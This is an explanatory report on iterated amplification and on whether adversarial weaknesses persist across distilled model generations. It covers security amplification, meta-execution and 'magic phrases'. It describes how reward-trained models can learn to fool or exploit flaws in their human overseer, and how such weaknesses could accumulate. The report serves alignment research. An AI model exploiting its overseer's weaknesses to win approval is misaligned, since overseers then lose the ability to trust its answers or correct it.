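# Whether adversarial weaknesses pass from one distilled model to the next under iterated amplification

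## Amplification, distillation and the question of inherited weaknesses

Iterated amplification is a scheme for training AI systems in which each model helps to train its successor. A person answers questions with the help of a model. A new model learns to give the answers they reached together, then takes over as the helper. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed the scheme for tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge on their own. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples, because one person cannot take in enough of such a task to tell whether a machine is doing it well.

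Each model in the series learns from a system that contains the previous model, so a fault in one model could pass to all the later ones. This report considers one type of fault, adversarial vulnerabilities (or "weaknesses"), which are kinds of input that reliably make a system behave badly and that an attacker could find.

### One question, two rounds

Christiano and his co-authors work through the example of a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. Suppose a planner has a model, M₀, that has learned to answer short questions roughly as she would. She splits the choice into smaller questions, asking M₀ which design would serve residents better, what each would cost and what might go wrong. M₀ answers each question immediately. She then weighs the answers, which takes value judgments as well as facts, and picks design B.

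Amplification means building a slower and more capable system out of a model in this way. The planner and her copies of M₀ form the amplified overseer, which supplies the training signal for the next model. The overseer need not be much better than M₀. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if ten agents working together do only 10 percent better than one alone, the next model can learn from them.

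The overseer is too slow for everyday use, so the developers collect many questions with the overseer's answers and train a new model, M₁, to give those answers without asking subquestions. This step is called distillation. The collection has to include small questions as well as big ones, because M₁ will soon be answering the small ones for the planner. It therefore also includes the overseer's answer to "What would design B cost?" To produce that answer, the planner asked M₀ about construction, upkeep and disruption to the streets, and added up the results.

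In the second round, the planner asks M₁ the same three subquestions about transit. M₁'s cost figure reflects construction, upkeep and disruption, which M₀ would have combined in a single guess. The planner's decision now rests on two layers of questions, although she asked only the first. The developers train M₂ to copy her new answers, then repeat the process. Each model in the series is called a generation.

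Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering a question with access to a model M. M₁ copies Amp(M₀), and M₂ copies Amp(M₁). If the copying were perfect, the series would approach a huge tree of people consulting other people, with no model in it. That limit assumes unlimited data, model capacity and training time, so a real series will fall short of it. Hubinger also notes that the model can stand in for the human some fixed fraction of the time with much the same effect, which would reduce the human's share of the work.

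The loop closely resembles the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The large difference is that the rules of Go determine who won, while no outside score exists in the planner's case. The only standard for a good answer is how she puts the pieces together, so if she misses a fault, nothing else in the loop is guaranteed to catch it.

### A phrase that breaks the model

Suppose M₀ reports that a plan is cheap and safe whenever the document containing it includes the words "autumn timetable". The phrase looks harmless, hardly any bids contain it, and nobody at the city has noticed the flaw. A contractor who discovers it can add a sentence about the autumn timetable to its bid. This is an attack, meaning an input or series of inputs that exploits a weakness. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano uses the word for any sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving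 cooperatively. The agent can be a human, and the attack can be a clever argument.

A system's security is how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly, while its reliability is how rarely it fails by chance on ordinary inputs. M₀ may be very reliable. The contractor needs only one bid that mentions the autumn timetable to exploit the weakness, but if one bid in a million mentions it, a random test on ten thousand bids has about a 1 percent chance of including any.

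Chance failures are a real problem for amplification, because consulting a model many times gives it many opportunities to slip. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the arithmetic for a model that misbehaves 1 percent of the time: chain ten of its decisions together so that any single failure spoils the result, and the whole fails 9.6 percent of the time. But there is a familiar cure, which is to ask several copies the same thing and let them vote. If ten copies each fail 1 percent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that five or more of them fail together is about one in 40 million. (The copies do need some randomness in how they answer, or they will all make the same slip. They also need answers that can be compared.)

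Voting does not help with the autumn timetable, because ten copies of M₀ shown the contractor's bid will all call it cheap and safe. Christiano makes the same point about copies of himself. An argument good enough to persuade one copy to sabotage the group will persuade ten copies. Voting helps only if the failures are independent, and here they have a common cause in the input. Either what each copy sees or what the overseer does with the answers has to change. Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for the problem of building a system that is harder to attack out of one that is easier to attack.

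### Consultation and copying

Whether the flaw in M₀ ends up in M₁ depends on what happens at two points in the loop.

The planner first has to consult M₀ about the contractor's bid. If she pastes the entire bid into her question, M₀ receives the phrase and returns an absurdly low cost. If she believes that figure, the phrase also works on the amplified overseer. She may instead compare the figure with similar projects and reject it. Or she may ask M₀ only about the table of track lengths, so that the phrase never reaches it. In these last two cases, M₀ is still vulnerable to the phrase but the overseer is not. Survival through consultation is the share of a model's weaknesses that can still be exploited in the overseer consulting it.

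Suppose she believed the figure. M₁ learns from the overseer's recorded answers. If these include glowing verdicts on a few dozen bids that mention the autumn timetable, M₁ can learn the pattern, and the training procedure cannot distinguish it from the planner's good judgment. If they include none, M₁ gets no direct training in the bad behaviour, though it might still react to the phrase, since models generalise in ways that are hard to predict. Survival through copying is the share of the overseer's weaknesses that appear in the distilled model.

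An inherited weakness has to survive both consultation and copying in every round. A sceptical planner can stop it at consultation, and a gap in the training data can stop it at copying. Because these causes are unrelated, we learn fairly little about one step from an experiment on the other.

### Imitation and reward

In distillation by imitation, developers use a record of the overseer's answers to train the new model to predict what the overseer would answer. The overseer never has to read anything the new model writes. It works with the training questions and with subanswers from its current helper, and its flaws affect its answers only when a question happens to trigger them.

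In distillation by reward, the new model instead proposes an answer, the overseer grades it, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. Hubinger calls this version approval-based amplification. The new model's drafts become inputs to the overseer, and training tries out many drafts and keeps whatever scores well. Suppose the planner pastes each draft into a question to M₀ when she grades it. Sooner or later a draft may mention the autumn timetable by accident and get top marks. Training then makes the phrase more common, and M₁ may come to put it into every plan it writes, without any contractor's involvement. Hubinger observes that this kind of training directly rewards a model for fooling the human into approving of it.

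What passes from one generation to the next depends on whether the model is trained by imitation or by reward. A model that imitates a fooled overseer can learn to be fooled by the same phrase. With reward training, the model can learn to use the phrase on the overseer, whether or not the phrase would fool the model itself. If M₁ then becomes the planner's helper, its habits will have been shaped by a weakness in her own grading.

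Reward is still tempting. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, so a model trained on approval may find good ideas that no person would have come up with. Hubinger also allows that such a model might be a more helpful assistant and so make the next overseer better at its job. He mentions a compromise in which the human grades the model's answer by estimating how far it is from what she would have done before seeing it. This makes the planner's standard harder to sway with a persuasive draft, although she still has to read the draft to measure the distance.

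### The 2018 implementation

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei built a small version of the loop using imitation, though they wrote that many important applications would probably use a learned reward instead. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on five toy problems from computer science, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. A short hand-written program took the place of the person.

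In one of the problems the model receives a rule σ that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to work out where an item x lands after many applications of the rule. The program splits the question in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

To find where x lands after ten applications, the program asks the model where x lands after five, and then where that item lands after five more. For a single application, it looks up the right answer. To limit calls to the program, the researchers trained a second network to imitate it, and the main model learned from the answers that this imitator and copies of the main model produced together. All of this ran in parallel, so the model and its overseer improved together rather than in separate generations.

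The researchers measured accuracy on fresh test problems and compared it with ordinary training, in which the model receives the correct answers. Amplification solved all five problems, at worst modestly slower than ordinary training, and used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-written program for each problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. The model was always somewhat less accurate than the overseer it was copying. The overseer was slightly less accurate on each deeper level of question than the model was on the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers at once, which is another case of chance errors compounding.

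Nobody seems to have attacked the trained model. The test problems were drawn at random, and the paper reports no search for a problem that would reliably defeat the model, or any check on whether the same problem would defeat the overseer. The work is evidence that the loop can teach a skill, but it doesn't address security. The route-finding problem did include a safeguard on consultation. The program asked the model for the next point on the route, checked the network of points to see whether that point was really adjacent, and returned a question mark if it was not. Such a check stops a wrong subanswer whether it came from chance or from an attacker, but it works only if the program can look up the truth, which the planner usually can't do.

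Richard Möhn and William Saunders got the original code running, although its notes, preserved in *rmoehn/amplification*, warned other researchers not to expect it to run. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* (2020), Möhn added failures to the overseer, and a tiny model learned to be more reliable than the overseer it was copying. The experiments concern only reliability, and Möhn acknowledged that they yielded few other insights. The result makes sense if the failures are scattered, because a learner that sees mostly right answers can treat the wrong ones as noise. But if the overseer gave a glowing verdict on every bid that mentions the autumn timetable, the error would look like a rule rather than noise to the learner.

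The name has since been used for language models. Deep Cogito, a San Francisco start-up, states in *Cogito v1 preview* that it trained its models by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". The programmer Willison (2025) records a first set of these models in April 2025 and a second in July, the largest with 671 billion parameters. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the method uses extra computation to produce better answers, then trains the model to give those answers without it. *LoOPSD* (2026) alternates between similar steps. The teacher is the model itself with a stretch of its layers run repeatedly. The student learns from the teacher's predictions and becomes the starting point for the next round, until no useful repetition is found or a preset limit is reached. Neither description includes a planner who might disbelieve a cost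 estimate, so a weakness can drop out at consultation only if the extra computation removes it.

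## Why a weakness could persist and accumulate

Christiano expects weaknesses to pass down the series, starting with those of people. Anyone's judgment goes badly wrong on some inputs, whether through trickery, threats or a bug in the software that collects the answers. Experience with computer security suggests that complicated systems have many such weaknesses. A model that imitates a person competently will behave badly on the same inputs, because the person would have. Training a model to win the person's approval doesn't avoid the problem, since anything that impairs her judgment can also win her approval.

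A poor copy of the planner might ignore a threat that would frighten her, because it has not learned how she reacts to threats. A more competent copy reproduces her reaction, so better distillation passes on this kind of weakness more completely.

### From one overseer to the next

The argument extends to an overseer that relies on a flawed model. Suppose that a mention of the autumn timetable makes M₀ estimate the upkeep of design B at $30 million, when the true figure is $300 million. The planner has asked M₀ for the costs of construction, upkeep and disruption separately. If she doesn't compare the upkeep figure with another city's, she adds it to $600 million for construction and $100 million for disruption, and reports a total of $730 million instead of $1 billion. Her arithmetic is correct, but the overseer now has M₀'s weakness because she trusted M₀. M₁ learns to give the overseer's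 total, so mentioning the autumn timetable lowers M₁'s answer as well.

A weakness that the planner misses once can be harder to notice in the next round. When she asks M₁ what design B would cost, she receives a single figure that is 27 percent too low. She no longer sees the upkeep figure, where the mistake was easiest to spot. She can ask M₁ for it, but M₁ learned about upkeep from an overseer that consulted M₀, so that answer may be wrong too.

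The human's own weaknesses persist more easily. She is part of every overseer, so a threat or clever argument that works on her can affect the training data again in each round, even if the previous model never learned to react to it.

### When the trigger is missing from the training data

An attacker's phrase is probably rare, so the overseer's records may not contain it. M₁ could still acquire the weakness by starting from M₀'s weights (the numbers that training adjusts), by generalising from the overseer's behaviour on related inputs, or by learning the same flaw independently.

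Developers often train a new model by continuing from the old one, which takes less computation than starting again. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, is trained this way, with the amplified network distilled back into the original one. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers closer to the overseer's. On bids that don't mention the autumn timetable, M₀'s reaction to the phrase has no effect on the answer, so training on those bids does not push the weights towards removing it. Most weights serve several functions, so this training may still damage the reaction by accident, and only experiments can show how often that happens. Starting each generation from fresh random weights would prevent the reaction from being carried over in this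 way, but it would mean repeating the whole training.

Starting from fresh weights won't protect M₁ from a weakness it can infer from similar examples. Suppose the planner is a little too generous to bidders who praise her previous decisions, and the records contain many mild compliments but no extravagant ones. A good imitator may work out that extravagant praise would sway her even more, and be swayed in the same way. Christiano's inheritance argument depends on this ability. A competent imitator can predict that some threats would work on the planner without seeing her response to every possible threat. M₁ is less able to infer the effect of an arbitrary phrase, because the overseer's behaviour on other bids contains few clues about the autumn timetable. Weaknesses that follow a broad pattern, such as giving in to flattery, should therefore survive this kind of copying more often than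 isolated quirks.

M₁ could also develop the flaw without inheriting it from M₀. It is trained on much the same documents as M₀ and probably has a similar architecture, so it may make the same mistake for the same reasons. Attacks can carry over between separately trained programs. FAR.AI found that an attack developed against the Go program KataGo won about 3 percent of its games against two other programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without any adjustment. That rate is low, but higher than human professionals achieve against those programs.

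This sort of transfer may occur because the data contain patterns that help to predict the right answer but that an attacker can easily disturb. Two models that learn from the same data will both come to rely on these patterns. This explanation doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gave a method for constructing adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) that exploit aberrations in one classifier rather than properties of the data. A second model is less likely to share such a flaw. If M₀'s reaction to the autumn timetable is an aberration of this kind, training M₁ from fresh weights might avoid it.

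How M₁ acquires the weakness affects what the planner can do about it. If M₁ copies her generosity to flatterers, she can help by becoming less generous to them. But if the flaw comes from the documents and the architecture, M₁ may relearn it even after the overseer has stopped making the mistake. Christiano accepts that some weaknesses will come from the learning process. When asked whether an image classifier trained with a method of his would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, he said yes. Existing classifiers already distil people's judgments about pictures, and his method would leave models vulnerable for the same reason. He hopes that security amplification can remove the weaknesses that come from the human. Developers would have to deal separately with those that training adds, and with any limit on the model's ability to represent secure behaviour.

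### An overseer too good to copy

The inheritance argument assumes a competent imitator, but a model that can't match its teacher may be worse than a faithful copy. Christiano's Arbital essay *Against mimicry* gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5 percent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

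If training rewards the robot for doing exactly what the person does, stacking slowly earns no reward, because the person never stacks slowly. The person knocks the blocks over in 5 percent of trials, so the robot scores highest by knocking them over every time. Christiano reaches the same result with two other common measures of similarity.

He was thinking mainly of imitating an amplified overseer. A fast model may find the overseer's bad answers easier to copy than its good ones, which may rest on hours of consultation that the model can't reproduce in one step. Suppose the planner usually checks a bid's cost against a dozen past projects, but occasionally skips the check and accepts the bidder's own number. M₁ may be unable to do the check in one step, but it can easily repeat the bidder's number. It could then do routinely what the planner did only occasionally, and any contractor could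 exploit that.

A measure that gives partial credit for near misses would solve the problem with the blocks, since slow stacking is clearly closer to success than a collapsed pile. It is much less clear how to measure the distance between two written answers. *Against mimicry* suggests falling back on maximisation, for instance by having someone rate how well the robot reproduced the intended behaviour. The difficulty of measuring distance is one reason to prefer reward to imitation, but a model trained on reward can learn to exploit the ratings.

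### Optimisation against the overseer

With reward, training searches for answers that the overseer likes. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, describes one way to do it. Once the overseer has scored a draft X, the training procedure changes the model's weights in proportion to

score(X) · ∇ log p(X)

Here p(X) is the probability the model gives the draft, and ∇ log p(X) is the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest. A high score produces a large weight update that makes the model more likely to write the same draft again.

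In a comment, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, raised the danger the planner faces when she grades drafts with M₀'s help. If a draft happens to exploit a weakness in the overseer, each high score makes similar drafts more likely, and eventually the model may give that answer nearly every time. This can happen even if the model neither understands the weakness nor wants to exploit it.

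William_S agreed, and thought that imitation has the same problem because the overseer can run a search of its own. For example, the planner might collect many drafts of a transit plan and pick the one M₀ rates highest. Suppose one draft in a million contains a phrase that M₀ overrates, and that any such draft beats every honest one. If she compares a thousand drafts, the winner has a 0.1 percent chance of containing the phrase. If she compares a million, the chance is 63 percent. The more drafts she compares, the more likely she is to pick one that wins only because M₀ overrates it. M₁ then learns from her records to produce such plans without searching.

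Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that training a model on the highest-scoring drafts is really reinforcement learning. A developer who wanted imitation could instead train the model on the answers the overseer ordinarily gives. Wei Dai similarly argued that if the overseer limits its search for safety, an imitator should reproduce the limited search. William_S replied that a person free to do anything can also run a full search. Telling her not to might make the system less capable, and someone would have to work out what a safe limited search looks like. Imitation is therefore less protective than it first appears, because a search can find the overseer's weaknesses whether it is run by the training procedure or by the person being imitated.

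William_S suggested two approaches that he hoped might work. The overseer might examine each new draft more thoroughly as the number of drafts grows. This works if, for each deceptive draft, some finite amount of scrutiny would expose it and the overseer can apply that much. Alternatively, the overseer could be very strict, rejecting many good drafts to avoid accepting a bad one. William_S admitted that both ideas still needed to be worked out.

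### Whether limits on training are enough

Wei Dai asked Christiano why he would use reward at all if the overseer might have security holes. He raised this in the comments on issue 62 of the Alignment Newsletter (August 2019), Shah's digest of AI safety research. Researchers had trained agents on learned rewards in Atari games and simulated robots without much trouble, but Wei Dai suspected this was only because they had used limited computation. He expected agents trained with more computation to find the flaws.

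One of Christiano's suggestions was to keep the trained model close to one that merely imitates the overseer. Developers can do this with a penalty that grows as the two models' behaviour diverges, or with a quantiliser, which takes drafts from the imitator and picks at random from the best-scoring few percent instead of taking the single best. Picking from the top 1 percent makes any given draft at most 100 times as likely as it was under the imitator. A draft that fools the evaluator, and that the imitator writes once in a million attempts, would then appear at most once in ten thousand.

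This protection can weaken over several generations. If the developers use each new model as the starting point for the next quantiliser, the share of drafts containing the trick can rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand, then to one in a hundred, and could reach every draft by the third round. They could prevent this by always measuring from the original imitator, but then training could never move far from it, and the scheme is meant to go well beyond what the first model could do. William_S also cautioned that a series of updates might move a system far from its original human demonstrators.

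Christiano called such limits tricky but possibly helpful. His larger concern was that developers will have to fix the weaknesses anyway. Searching through many actions for the best-rated one is a good way to solve problems, and he thought a competitive system would need to do it when in use, whatever happened in training. Amplification also strengthens the search people already do for a good plan. If their judgment has exploitable flaws, more searching will find them.

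Wei Dai answered that a search by the overseer is probably safer than a search by the training procedure, because the overseer knows the particular situation. It can decide how many plans to consider and try to avoid generating any that might trigger a flaw. With reward training, designers have to choose the safeguards in advance and apply them to every situation. Christiano said he mostly hoped to solve the problem through security amplification. Wei Dai had already assumed something like this, and was worried about mistakes people might introduce when breaking tasks into pieces.

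The two men therefore disagreed less about limits on training than about how much searching an overseer can be trusted to do. Neither claimed that the limits would be enough. Wei Dai's point is a good reason to prefer a planner who considers ten plans carefully to a procedure that tries ten million blindly, but it is less reassuring if the planner doesn't know which phrases to avoid.

The overseer might also learn from its mistakes. FAR.AI acknowledges that people can correct a learned reward during training, but warns that a model may find new exploits faster than people can respond, or may learn to trick them. A reader objected that the reward only has to be right about the answers the model currently gives, and that frequent human feedback can keep it so. FAR.AI replied that this might take an impractical number of corrections if each one fixes only a single exploit. The objection also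 relies on a person who can recognise a bad answer, and iterated amplification is meant for tasks where people often can't.

### FAR.AI's risk ratings

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares several approaches to training AI safely. In each, a "helper" model assists in training or checking a "main system" that people will eventually use. The paper rates each approach on whether the main system could exploit the helper's weaknesses and whether it would have an incentive to. These ratings are the researchers' subjective judgments.

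| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit the helper | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

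In imitative amplification, the helper is the model that first learned by imitation, and the main system develops from it. The helper sends questions to copies of itself and relies on good answers, so it has an incentive to avoid questions that would make a copy fail. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model gains from any answer that the helper overrates.

A model is unusually able to cause errors in its own copies because it has the same weaknesses and perhaps some information about them. If one bad question gets into the tree of subquestions, its answer could "infect" the rest. Whether the model would do itself much harm is still uncertain. As FAR.AI notes, recognising a dangerous question could be easier than inventing one, in which case the same information would help more with defence than with attack.

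The medium rating applies only to distillation by imitation, but Christiano said in the discussion under William_S's post that he usually has reinforcement learning in mind. When an overseer grades the new model's drafts, the model has the same incentive that FAR.AI rates as high for the first two approaches in the table. It seems reasonable to regard distillation by reinforcement learning as riskier than imitation, although the table has no separate row for it.

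The low-incentive argument also assumes that the helper can recognize what to avoid. M₀ does not recognize that the autumn timetable affects it, and the planner doesn't know this either, so she may innocently paste the contractor's bid into a question.

### A simple count

Weaknesses can persist without accumulating. Whether they accumulate depends on how many each round removes and how many it adds. The following count is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let V(n) be the number of weaknesses in generation n. Then

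V(n+1) = s·t·V(n) + a

where s is the share that survives consultation, t is the share of those that survives copying, and a is the number of new weaknesses that a round adds.

Suppose half the weaknesses survive consultation (s = 0.5), 80 percent of those survive copying (t = 0.8), and each round adds six new ones (a = 6). Then 40 percent of a model's weaknesses reach its successor. If the first model has 20 weaknesses, the next three have 14, 11.6, and about 10.6, and the number approaches 10 over further rounds. It approaches 10 however many weaknesses the first model has. If all weaknesses survive both steps (s = t = 1), the number keeps growing by six each round.

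Whenever s·t is below 1, the number of weaknesses settles at a/(1 − s·t), which rises steeply as s·t approaches 1. With the same six additions per round, the number settles at 6 if a perfect filter removes every inherited weakness, at 10 if 40 percent survive, at 60 if 90 percent do, and at 600 if 99 percent do.

The number of weaknesses can stay steady while many of the weaknesses themselves change. When the series has settled at 10, each model has inherited four weaknesses and acquired six. If a contractor found the autumn timetable phrase in M₀, it would have only about a 6 percent chance of still working three generations later, but he could look for a new phrase and would have as many to find as before.

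The count's most misleading assumption is probably that all weaknesses are equally likely to survive. Suppose instead that 40 percent of new weaknesses always survive and the rest never do. The average survival rate for new weaknesses is still 40 percent, but each round now adds 2.4 weaknesses that never go away. Starting from a model with no weaknesses, the total reaches about 28 after ten rounds and keeps growing. A filter that removes most weaknesses can therefore still let them accumulate if it misses the same kind every time.

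A count of weaknesses also ignores severity. One phrase that makes a model approve any contract is worse than ten that shift a cost estimate by 1 percent. The count doesn't measure security either, since a model with a hundred flaws that nobody can find is harder to attack than a model with one obvious flaw. Weaknesses may also be correlated. Ten phrases that work for the same reason count as ten weaknesses, but a single change to the training data might remove them all.

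The number of new weaknesses per round, a, probably won't stay fixed if the developers train by reward. As they try more drafts in each round, they are more likely to find and reward ones that the overseer overrates. If a rises by one every round, the total keeps growing even when only 40 percent of weaknesses survive each round, eventually by about 1.7 per round.

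## How breaking questions down could filter weaknesses out

When the planner asked M₀ only about the table of track lengths, M₀ never received the contractor's phrase. She may have narrowed the question for convenience, but Christiano proposes making this a rule. If no copy of a model reads enough of an input to be attacked through it, the copies may be safer together than any one alone, and the next model can learn from their safer answers.

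### What security amplification requires

Security amplification uses an agent A to build a significantly more secure agent, A⁺. A⁺ can be much slower than A, for example taking a day to answer instead of a second. Christiano measures security by how hard bad inputs are to find rather than by how many there are, because nobody will come across them in practice if they are hard enough to find.

Each round should multiply the difficulty of an attack. Suppose an attacker needs an hour to find an input that breaks the first agent. After twenty rounds, he needs 21 hours if each round adds an hour, but about 120 years if each round doubles the time. Difficulty is not really a single number, since a programmer and a con artist will find different attacks easy, but Christiano asks only that some measure of it rise this steeply.

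The first agent must already be fairly secure. If random questions often break A, then the small questions that A answers as part of A⁺ will often break it too. Christiano thinks people are secure enough to be the first agent, because other people can't reliably exploit a careful person.

The method also has to remove weaknesses without anyone knowing what they are. If the planner knew about the autumn timetable phrase, she could delete it from every bid. A capable enough A⁺ might eventually discover the phrase itself, but Christiano doesn't count that as security amplification. He wants to protect weak agents as well as capable ones, and the attacker may be cleverer than the overseer and know phrases the overseer would never think of.

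### The magic phrase

Christiano proposes meta-execution, in which many copies of an agent answer a question without any copy seeing the whole of it. The copies exchange messages made up of text and labels, and each label stands for another message or another copy. A copy can open a label, start a new copy, send a message and read the reply, or finish by giving its answer. The original input is also behind a label, so the first copy knows the input exists but hasn't read it. The copies share a fixed budget of perhaps a billion operations, and a copy that asks for help has to give away part of its share.

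Christiano imagines an agent that fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". He calls this a magic phrase, and the autumn timetable is another example. Suppose an attacker sends the sentence "The driver is not playing solitaire." The copies could divide up the reading like this:

| The copy's job | What the copy reads |
|---|---|
| Divide the input into words | A string with the list of characters [a] |
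| Work out the grammar | A sentence with the list of words [b] |
| Stand for one word and answer questions about it | "not", "playing" or "solitaire", but only one of them |
| State the meaning | The claim that [c] has the property [d] |
| Explain [d] | Lacking the property [e] |
| Explain [e] | Currently doing the action [f] |

The copy working on the grammar can ask whether a word is a verb without learning which verb it is. The copy that explains [d] knows that someone lacks a property, but not that the property has anything to do with cards. Together the copies work out what the sentence claims, though none of them reads the three words in a row. They can build the system's reply in equally small pieces, asking for the first character and then the rest, and using yes-or-no questions to determine each character. Some software for language models similarly separates the text an attacker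 controls from the model that makes decisions.

Christiano then makes the problem harder by supposing that the agent fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. Showing it one letter at a time would not be enough, because it might guess the ending after reading "not playing so". The copies also write messages as they work, and one could contain the phrase. They can't deliberately avoid the phrase because they don't know it is dangerous.

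His solution is to have the copies make some choices at random. They should be suspicious of the input and vary their wording, so that an outsider has little control over the exact sentences they produce. Suppose a copy has to mention that somebody has stopped his card game, and it chooses at random among a thousand equally good ways to say this. Even an attacker who has steered the discussion to this point gets his phrase only 0.1 percent of the time. Instead of just typing three words, he now has to arrange a situation in which the copies are likely to produce those words themselves.

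The phrase will still come up by accident, and more often in a longer computation. If a computation contains 20 sentences like this one, it has about a 2 percent chance of including the phrase. Voting can reduce these chance failures. If the developers run the whole computation three times and take the majority answer, at least two runs have to fail, which happens about 0.12 percent of the time. Voting was useless against the contractor's bid because every copy failed together, but random wording makes the failures more independent.

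This is more convincing for strange phrases than for natural ones. Christiano accepts that the method can't rescue an agent that fails on words as common as "one more". The phrase "autumn timetable" may be nearly as difficult. A contractor could describe the train service changes planned for October, and a copy summarising them would have only a few short ways to do it. If it wrote "autumn timetable" one time in five, a computation with five such summaries would include the phrase about two times in three. A majority vote across such computations would then make failure more likely.

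Reading a thousand-word bid one word at a time also sounds very slow. To avoid this, Christiano spreads the work over several rounds. One overseer breaks sentences into words, and the next model learns to handle a sentence in a single step. The overseer that consults this model then only has to break the bid into sentences. Overseers can take more care when their tasks are smaller.

Christiano spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. The experiments made him more optimistic about these claims, though he was unsure whether the method was a practical way to automate programming. He also proposed a test in which people act as the copies. The experimenters would choose a simple idea, design inputs to expose the players to it, and see whether the group could still make decisions without anyone encountering it. He has since added a note to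 his original proposal saying that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, although he still finds the basic approach plausible.

### Why simpler questions should be safer

The magic phrase is only one type of weakness. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano suggests a general reason why breaking questions down should help, which is that an attack needs a certain amount of complexity. A question like "Is 7 larger than 5?" leaves little room for a clever argument or a peculiar phrase. If a group can answer a hard question by answering only questions this simple, none of its members should encounter an attack.

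To define complexity, he imagines asking a person to pick a question at random. The person can use any method that isn't deliberately harmful, such as typing random characters or asking about something that happened to them. Let µ(Q) be the probability that they pick the question Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

If the logarithm is to base 2, complexity is measured in bits. A question that the person picks about once in a million times has a complexity of 20 bits, and each further bit halves its chances. Complexity has little to do with length, since a long but familiar question can be less complex than a short string of random letters. It reflects how many questions the person would have to pick before Q came up, so Christiano can use it to measure how hard an attack is to find.

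Half the time, the person uses one particular method. They pick a question at random, imagine a group breaking it down, and choose one of the subquestions. Suppose that every question has N subquestions, and that the subquestion q can come from any of the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on. The chance of reaching q through Q₁ is ½ × µ(Q₁) × 1/N. Adding up all the routes gives a minimum for the probability of q:

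µ(q) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

A subquestion is therefore simple if it could have come from many different questions. Christiano's example is asking when some event happened. A group might need the date to decide whether the event caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu, and somebody who sees only the request for a date can't tell which.

With 16 subquestions per question, 2N is 32. If more than 32 equally likely questions could have led to a subquestion q, then q must be simpler than any of them. Identifying one of 32 equally likely questions takes 5 bits of information, since 2⁵ = 32. So the formula guarantees that a subquestion is simpler only if it leaves out about 5 bits about the original question.

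Suppose that 1,024 questions could have led to q, and that each has a complexity of 40 bits. Together they have a probability of 1,024/2⁴⁰, or 2⁻³⁰. Dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁵, so q has a complexity of at most 35 bits. Moving from the original question to q discards 10 bits of information about the original and makes the question at least 5 bits simpler. If the planner pastes a contractor's entire bid into her subquestion, she discards almost nothing, and under the formula the subquestion can be up to 5 bits more complex than the question she started with.

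These figures are conservative, because the person might also pick a simple question like q directly, without breaking down a harder one. The questions people actually ask also vary, which makes it harder to guess the original question from one of its parts.

The simplest attack on the group should then be more complex than the simplest attack on one member. Suppose that no question below 40 bits can break a single member, and that breaking a question down always makes it at least 3 bits simpler. A 42-bit question might break a member who read it whole, but the group would split it into subquestions of at most 39 bits, which are safe. The same is true of any question below 43 bits, so an attack on the group needs at least 43. For someone picking questions at random, a particular 43-bit question takes eight times as long to find as a 40-bit one. A second group, built out of groups like the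 first, would need attacks of at least 46 bits. Christiano wants every round to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack in this way.

A real attacker with a copy of M₀ can test phrases on it and improve the promising ones, rather than picking at random. The measure partly allows for this, because Christiano also applies it to distributions of questions, asking how much selection it would take to turn the person's random picks into the attacker's questions. But a complex attack is hard to find only if the attacker has no good way to narrow the search.

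### Testing 100 million questions

Questions can't be broken down forever, and those that aren't broken down further must be safe without more help. Christiano proposes checking them by brute force. People would search for a question that makes a test subject behave badly. The subject would be a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom colleagues have briefed on every danger they can think of.

Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, so ten people produce 2 million. Christiano suspects that if they made some effort to look for attacks, they would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as by picking questions at random. Their 2 million questions would then turn up as many attacks as 20 million to 2 billion random ones, so he thinks it would be easy to check whether 100 million random questions include an attack. Developers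 could also mix the testers' questions in with those they already use to collect training data.

Christiano would be surprised if this search succeeded against a careful overseer, and he thinks developers could probably strengthen the overseer if it did. He feels "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰. He doesn't know where attacks would start to appear between those numbers.

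A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. An overseer limited to the amount of text Christiano considers safe can read only very small pieces at a time. Researchers call this low-bandwidth oversight. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person can read as much of the input as time allows.

A test of 100 million questions could probably catch wrong answers to questions that mention the autumn timetable. If one question in a million mentions it, the test would include about a hundred examples. Somebody would still have to recognise that the answers were wrong, which may be difficult if the error is a plausible cost estimate. A phrase that appears once in 10 billion questions would have only about a 1 percent chance of appearing in the test.

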